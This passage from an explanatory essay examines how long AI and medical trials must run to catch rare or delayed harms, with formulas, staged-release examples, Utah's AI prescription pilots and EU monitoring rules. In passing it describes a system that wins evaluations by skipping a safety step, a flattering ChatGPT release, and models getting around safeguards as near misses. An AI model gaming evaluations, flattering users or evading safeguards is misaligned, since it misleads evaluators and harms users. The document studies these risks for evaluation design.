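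Harms often come before benefits. Cancer drugs tend to cause side effects before they help. Surgery can kill one patient within a week and give others many more years, so a one-month trial might favor not operating on anyone. A system may also be able to score high early without behaving aggressively, since GPT-6 Astra came first in the simulated shops without lying.

The effect also depends on how the evaluator uses the score. If an evaluator uses a trial of 1,000 tasks only to reject systems that don't work, then chooses the cheapest of the rest, System B's extra 0.10 per task gives it no advantage. But if the evaluator tries ten variants and keeps the top scorer, that 0.10 determines which one is kept.

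A separate check on harm can replace a lot of testing. When losses appear immediately, B wins 95% of trials of 1,000 tasks. Suppose B earns its extra 0.10 by skipping a safety step, and an inspector who reads its code notices this four times out of five. B then wins only 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time, about the same as in a trial of 60,000 tasks without an inspector. The inspection works just as well if the loss takes 90 days to appear.

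### The hot stove effect

When a rare loss does occur during a trial, people may become too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's story, retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

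The effect arises because people repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. People who overestimate an option keep using it and discover their mistake, but those who underestimate it stop using it and never find out. The effect is strongest for risky options because their results vary more and are more likely to start badly.

This can happen even when people don't abandon an option completely. In an example from Denrell (2024), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice. If the two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more.

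Suppose a learner's first two results average +1. The ten later results will average about zero, so the final average will be about 2/12, or +0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more result follows, which dilutes them much less, and the final average will be about −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts affect the final average more. Over all possible starts, the mean final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. If the results vary five times as much, the error is five times as large.

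The learners in this example err by letting early results decide how much more evidence to collect, although they add up their results correctly. The same error can also produce overestimates. A developer who stops testing a product after a good start, but tests further after a bad one, will tend to overestimate it. With Denrell's numbers reversed, the final average would be +0.14.

More samples eventually remove the bias, but someone who has given up on an option collects no more samples of it. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports simulations in which learners became too cautious when they gave recent results a lot of weight, rarely tried anything but their current favorite, or both. Denrell and March found that learning more slowly reduces the bias, because each bad result then has less effect on what people choose next. But slow learners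 also take longer to drop options that really are bad.

### Choices made from experience

Until the rare loss occurs, people tend to make the opposite mistake. Psychologists study this by showing people two buttons with hidden odds. People can click each button as often as they like to see what it pays before making one choice that counts. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined 80 datasets with more than 45,000 such choices and compared them with choices by people who had only read the odds.

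In one cited experiment, people chose between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, since it loses 3.2 on average. Among people who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options by clicking.

Many of the people who clicked had probably never seen the loss. When one option was safe, people typically clicked only 14 times across both options, and someone who clicks the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never losing. In all the experiments where people decided how long to sample, at least one possible outcome never came up in 36% of cases. But people also gave rare events less weight when researchers had largely removed this sampling error, so small samples aren't the whole explanation. The difference between reading and clicking was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and much smaller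 when both were risky.

Doctors face the same problem with rare side effects. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes a seizure in as few as two of every 10,000 children. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) calculate that at this rate a doctor would have to give 3,466 shots for an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. In this case, a doctor's relaxed attitude to the risk does no harm, because the vaccine's benefits far outweigh its risks.

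Giving rare events too little weight doesn't always make people bold. Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, had 20 students play two games, each with 144 unmarked keys and 100 turns. In one game, a new key paid one shekel nine times out of ten and otherwise cost ten, so trying new keys lost money on average. The other game swapped the gains and losses, so trying new keys made money on average. Pressing a key again paid nothing in either game.

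By the last 20 turns, students were trying new keys 69% of the time in the game where rare disasters made this lose money, and 31% of the time in the game where rare big wins made it profitable. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people likewise took the risky option 79% of the time when its rare outcome was a large loss, but only 24% of the time when it was a large win.

A short trial can be unfair to a risky system if most of the system's value comes from a few large successes, as with accelerated approval of cancer drugs.

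Most of these experiments involve small sums and no expert advice, so companies with statisticians may make fewer mistakes, although statisticians still can't see a rare loss in data that don't contain one.

### How the two errors fit together

Hertwig and Wulff describe how the same person can make both errors at different times. People give too little attention to a rare harm until they experience it, and then they may give it too much.

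Suppose someone uses System B until its first loss and then returns to System A for good. This rule works badly whether B is worse or better than A. If the loss occurs once in 20,000 tasks, B will on average earn 2,000 more than A would have before losing 4,000. The user ends up 2,000 worse off and should have switched back sooner. If the loss occurs once in 100,000 tasks, B will on average earn an extra 10,000 before losing 4,000. The user is then 6,000 ahead but gives up the better system by returning to A.

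Caution after a loss can fade. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though it stayed below its earlier level. Most people can't easily give up driving, so these drivers may have relaxed as they gained more experience of driving safely.

People who can avoid an activity entirely don't get that experience. Hertwig and Wulff note that it also matters whether people can see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. After one loss, a company could get this information by leaving a small share of its tasks on System B, provided it could withstand another loss.

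### How often early results hold up

Famous cases can't show how common such errors are. Doctors remember CAST and Vioxx because treatments that seemed promising turned out to kill people. They have less reason to talk about a trial whose result stayed the same with longer follow-up. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe several such trials. In one, a clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks reduced deaths after one year and still showed a benefit after ten. In another, a tuberculosis vaccine still gave some protection after 55 years.

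Web companies have similar examples. Sigerson and colleagues report that a badge Pinterest tested raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The experts they consulted say that little public research has systematically tracked effects over time, so their view that reversals are rare rests largely on their own experience.

The best count from online tests is still from Zhang and colleagues, who found 95% agreement between Netflix's two-week predictions and its 63-day results. The predictions showed a significant effect for about 13.5% of the 1,098 versions tested, compared with 21% after 63 days. When the predictions were wrong, they more often missed an effect than showed one that was absent from the 63-day results.

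However, Netflix's 63-day result averages all 63 days, including the two weeks used for the prediction, so some of the agreement between them comes from that overlap. For example, if a change raises viewing by 1 minute a day for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2 minutes a day, the 63-day average is (14 × 1 − 49 × 0.2)/63, or about +0.07 minutes a day. Netflix would record a small gain even though the change had been lowering viewing since day 15.

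In medicine, Fitzpatrick and colleagues' review covers much longer periods, with a median of eight years of follow-up after the original trial. It includes 155 analyses, of which 136 fit one of these patterns:

| Original trial | Later follow-up | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Benefit | 53 |
| No significant difference | No significant difference | 34 |
| Harm | Harm | 2 |
| No significant benefit | Benefit | 21 |
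| Benefit | No longer significant | 12 |
| No significant harm | Harm | 14 |

The conclusion stayed the same in 89 of the 136 analyses, or 65%. In the other 47, the treatment was only slightly more likely to have looked too good in the original trial (26 analyses) than not good enough (21).

Of the 16 analyses that found harm in the follow-up, 14 had found none in the original trial. For benefits, the figure was 21 of 74. This is the best evidence in the review that short trials miss harms more often than benefits. But doctors usually abandon a treatment that clearly hurts people during a trial, so researchers have less reason to follow those patients for another eight years. The review also has no category for harms that appeared early and then faded, so it can't show how often a trial made a treatment look more dangerous than it was.

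Results can differ between the two columns even when the treatment's effect stayed the same. More deaths over a longer period can make a steady difference statistically significant. Patients may also switch treatments after the trial, as in the cancer trials, and only seven of the 113 follow-up studies took this into account. Of the 21 late benefits, 15 involved a different outcome from the one in the original trial, such as deaths from heart disease instead of heart attacks. When researchers kept the same outcome, 42 of 54 early benefits (78%) lasted.

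An early benefit in Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trials was more likely to hold up over eight more years on the same measure than a benefit on a surrogate, such as tumor shrinkage, was to be followed by proof of longer survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs with accelerated approval showed longer survival. *Assessment of Surrogate End Point Trends in Clinical Trials* found that Japan approved 212 cancer drugs on surrogates from 2001 to 2020. Of these, 37 later had a completed survival study, and 15 of the studies were positive. Some of the drugs without a positive study may also prolong life, and the patients and treatments differ too much from those in Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trials for an exact comparison.

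## How long an AI evaluation needs to run

Evaluators can calculate how long a trial must run before a clean record provides meaningful evidence, although they cannot know in advance whether a good early result will last.

### A minimum length

Let p be the lowest harm rate that would change the decision, r the number of uses per day, and L the latency in days. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs 3/p uses without a harm to rule out a rate of p, and collecting them takes 3/(p × r) days. A harm from the last of those uses takes another L days to appear. The minimum length is therefore

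T = L + 3/(p × r).

Suppose a chatbot may cause a serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the harm appears 60 days later. The evaluator needs 300,000 conversations. The last column of the table shows how many harms the chatbot would cause during the trial at that rate.

| Conversations per day | Days to collect 300,000 | Minimum length | Harms caused by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 60 days | about 600 |
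| 100,000 | 3 | 63 days | 63 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 120 days | 6 |
| 500 | 600 | 660 days | 3 |

With a million conversations a day, the company gets all the exposure it needs in about seven hours and spends the rest of the 60 days waiting for harm to appear. More users wouldn't shorten the wait, and they would add to the harm. With 500 conversations a day, collecting enough of them takes 600 days, so it hardly matters whether the harm appears immediately or after 60 days. The two parts of the formula are equal at 5,000 conversations a day. The length of an evaluation therefore depends mainly on latency for mass products and on exposure for rarely used systems.

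The choice of p depends on what the system is worth. If an average conversation is worth ten cents to the user and a harm costs $10,000, the benefits and harms cancel out at one harm per 100,000 conversations. For System B, the break-even rate was 1 in 40,000. At 500 tasks a day, with losses that take 90 days to appear, ruling out that rate takes 90 + 240 = 330 days, compared with the 30 days of the trial that B won.

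T is a minimum because it assumes the test records no harms, and even a fairly safe system can cause one by chance. A chatbot that causes harm in only one of a million conversations, a tenth of the rate that matters, still has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in 300,000. An evaluator who allows one harm needs about 474,000 conversations for the same confidence, and the chance of failing this chatbot falls to 8%.

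### When the formula gives too short a time

The formula assumes that somebody recognizes each harm. If evaluators notice only one harm in five, they need five times as many conversations. At 5,000 a day, that raises the minimum from 120 days to 360.

It also assumes a single latency, L, but real harms take different amounts of time to appear. If half of them take longer than 60 days, an evaluator who stops 60 days after the last conversation will miss half of the harms from the final day's conversations. L should be long enough for nearly all harms to appear. If the harm comes from months of use rather than one conversation, the evaluator should count people instead of conversations and follow each person for months.

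The most demanding assumption is that nothing else commonly causes the same harm. People also become depressed or lose touch with friends for other reasons, so an evaluator can't attribute every case to the chatbot and needs a control group. Suppose the harm's background rate is ten times the rate that the chatbot might add. By the formula used earlier for mental health crises on ChatGPT, each group then needs about 165/p uses, 55 times as many as the rule of three requires. At a million conversations a day, collecting enough data for both groups takes 33 days, compared with seven hours under the rule of three. At 5,000 a day, it takes 18 years.

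### Widening access in steps

The company with a million conversations a day could stop at 300,000 conversations, wait 60 days and then decide. It would learn as much about harms of this frequency in the same time, and cause about three of them instead of 600.

In a *staged release*, a developer widens access in steps, each depending on the results of the one before. Small early steps protect people if the harm is more common than expected. Suppose the developer allows 3,000 conversations, then 30,000, then 300,000, with a 60-day wait after each. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 conversations, the first step causes about three harms and the developer can stop there. Starting with 300,000 would have caused about 300. The staged release takes six months of waiting instead of two.

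A staged rollout protects people from a late harm only if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. A company that widened access every two weeks would have done so four times by day 56, before the first harm appeared on day 60. OpenAI rolled out its flattering version of ChatGPT over two days, which offered almost no protection against slow harms.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Utah is using staged release for an AI that prescribes drugs. In a pilot announced in October 2026, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles, and the app chooses from preapproved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app offers only topical drugs and doesn't treat severe acne, and the pilot will run until October 5, 2027.

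ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. The last column here applies the rule of three to each stage.

| Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do | Highest harm rate that a clean record allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 4 weeks | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
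| Later patients | | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalation | |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the later reviews as more frequent, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. Before each step, the app must have reached 95% agreement with physicians and caused no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

A clean first stage would show very little about the AI's own safety. The limit of 3% is high, and it applies to the AI together with two physicians who can stop a bad prescription. The physicians' rate of agreement with the AI is more useful evidence, but 100 patients are too few to measure it precisely. If physicians agreed with only 93% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app would still reach 95 out of 100 about three times in ten. Nolla reports over 96% agreement in earlier cases.

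The first two stages could finish in 12 weeks. That is plenty of time to notice a rash, which usually appears within days or weeks, but a skin cancer mistaken for a stubborn pimple might take longer to discover. Patients who join in the last week of the second stage count toward the 500 even though they have barely started treatment.

The pilot still seems reasonable, mostly for reasons other than its 500 patients. Doctors have prescribed acne creams for decades, and an app that can't invent a treatment has few ways to do serious damage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives Nolla a reason to care about harms that appear after a stage has ended, because it forbids the company to disclaim liability for them in its terms of service.

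The same numbers would be less reassuring for stronger drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of those 1,000 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be 0.3%, or one patient in 333. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The state has begun an independent review.

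### When the first harm is a catastrophe

Staged release relies on someone noticing the first few harms and stopping the system before it harms more people. If the first harm is a pandemic that a model helped somebody start, stopping the model afterwards does little good.

The formula also requires impossibly long trials for such harms. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, and a regulator will accept an average of one death per billion conversations. Then p is one in 10^15. Even at a billion conversations a day, collecting 3/p of them would take more than 8,000 years. Each day of that trial would carry the same risk as a day of ordinary use, so a longer trial would give the catastrophe more chances to happen.

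The decision then has to rest on evidence that people can collect without the catastrophe occurring. Testers can check whether a model can cause the harm, for instance by having experts seek its help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory step. If the model can't help them despite their best efforts, the number of people who use it matters much less. But this evidence can go out of date when someone finds a better way to prompt the model or gives it new tools.

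If the model is capable of the harm, the case for release depends on the barriers around it. Testers can attack a barrier thousands of times a day, far more often than real criminals would. Suppose a filter on the model and a screening check at a laboratory supplier each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts, and testers can check each barrier separately with about 3,000 attempts instead of checking the pair with three million. Independence is doubtful, though, because an attacker who can fool the filter may also know how to fool the supplier.

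Evaluators can also shorten an evaluation by counting near misses, such as a model getting around security safeguards. If the model does this a thousand times as often as it causes a catastrophe, evaluators can measure the near-miss rate with a thousandth of the exposure. Near misses then serve as a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the outcome of interest, so their absence is reassuring only if a catastrophe would have to begin with one.

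Some releases are irreversible. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. That developer can't rely on fixing problems after release, so it needs stronger evidence beforehand.

### Two proposals for longer evidence

Two papers from October 2026 examine slower, less dramatic harms. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn that finding no unacceptable reply in testing doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. They imagine somebody who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer could be sympathetic and plausible enough for a reviewer to approve, yet the person could gradually become unable to see the disagreement any other way.

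They propose that companies selling a companion or a regular personal adviser should provide evidence about sustained use before deploying it. Companies would report whom they studied, for how long, and with which settings, since a chatbot that remembers past conversations may affect people differently from one that doesn't. Simulated users could help testers find bad patterns, but Li and colleagues note that simulated distress can't show what happens to people.

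One objection to long evaluations is that they are expensive and delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should match the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a companion. Developers could also try easily reversible safeguards while better evidence comes in. This is sensible, but the paper sets no minimum duration, so a company could call two weeks "sustained use." The formula could supply a minimum if someone had a rough idea of how long the risk takes to appear.

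In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) propose a "lifespan-calibrated" evaluation that divides users of all ages into six groups and tests for the problems each group is most likely to have. It doesn't follow anyone for a lifetime. They propose this because they think developers usually test as if every user were a typical adult. A teenager, for example, may find it hard to stop talking to an AI companion, while an 80-year-old may be easier to deceive and still control a large bank account.

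Under one proposed plan, simulated users of different ages would first test a model. Specialists such as child psychologists and experts on aging would then investigate the findings. After release, independent monitors would track each age group to catch harms that build up over months.

Evaluating each group separately requires more conversations. If people over 65 have 2% of the conversations with the chatbot in the earlier example, a product with a million conversations a day needs 15 days to collect 300,000 from them, which brings the whole evaluation to 75 days. A product with 5,000 conversations a day would need more than eight years. The plan is therefore feasible for the largest chatbots but not for most small ones, at least for harms this rare.

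Both papers acknowledge that it is hard to tell what the AI caused. In MIT's four-week trial, for instance, heavy users were lonelier, but it was hard to tell whether the chatbot was the reason. Li and colleagues note that in the trial's updated results, the version of ChatGPT people were assigned had no significant effect. Williams and Scurrell add that age is hard to separate from generation. If today's teenagers react differently from today's 50-year-olds, the reason could be their age or that they grew up with smartphones. Random assignment can show whether the chatbot caused a change, but not whether age or generation explains the difference between the two groups.

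Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To notice that a chatbot has flattered someone for three months, a company has to keep and search three months of intimate conversations. Li and colleagues would limit how much companies collect and how long they keep it, though a short retention period would make slow harms harder to find.

### What EU law will require after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively collect and analyze data on how those systems perform after release, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and cover the systems "throughout their lifetime", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 72*. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models such as those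 behind ChatGPT.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a European committee time to publish the standards companies will use to comply.

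Watching a system for its whole lifetime solves the problem of a short window, but some outcomes never become visible. An employer whose AI rejects a good applicant doesn't find out how well that person would have done the job. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, also want audits throughout a system's life, but warn that true outcomes may be delayed or unavailable. They recommend that auditors estimate the risk that a system is breaking a rule instead of waiting for certainty.

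Auditors also need to agree beforehand on the rule they will use to judge a system. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants. Its developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, under which a given score means the same risk for both groups, so more years of data could not have settled the dispute.

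Few companies seem ready for long-term monitoring. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

### What people lose while they wait

While people wait for a system to be released, they go without its benefits. The chatbot with a million conversations a day, each worth ten cents, provides $6 million of benefits in 60 days. If there is a 10% chance that it causes a $10,000 harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and it is otherwise harmless, the expected harm over 60 days is also $6 million. If that chance is only 2%, an immediate release does more good than harm on average during those 60 days, even though nobody could see the harm until the 60 days were over.

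Driverless cars could save lives, and a long evaluation would delay that benefit. According to Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, proving a 20% improvement in safety requires 11 billion miles of driving. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about 54 years.

Suppose self-driving cars that are 20% safer than human drivers could replace them for 100 billion miles of driving a year. At RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 1,090 people would die over that distance with human drivers and 872 with self-driving cars, so each year of waiting would mean 218 more deaths. If the cars were five times as safe as human drivers, each year of waiting would mean 872 more deaths.

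Suppose the regulator lets the cars on the road and they are 20% more dangerous than human drivers. The extra deaths would probably be statistically clear after about 15 billion miles, which the cars would drive in about eight weeks. By then they would have killed about 33 more people than human drivers would have. So even a regulator who thought it 80% likely that the cars were worse would save lives on average by allowing them now instead of waiting a year. Releasing them would lose an expected 26 lives (0.8 × 33), while waiting would lose about 44 (0.2 × 218).

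No company could put that many cars on the road at once, and a regulator has better choices than all or nothing. A pilot in a few cities, as Kalra and Paddock recommended, would save some lives early and put fewer at risk. The calculation also gives equal weight to deaths the cars cause and deaths they prevent, which many people would dispute.

The case for going ahead depends mainly on seeing the harm quickly and being able to take the cars off the road. If it took another year to detect the extra deaths, a mistaken release would cause about 250 of them instead of 33, and the same regulator should wait.
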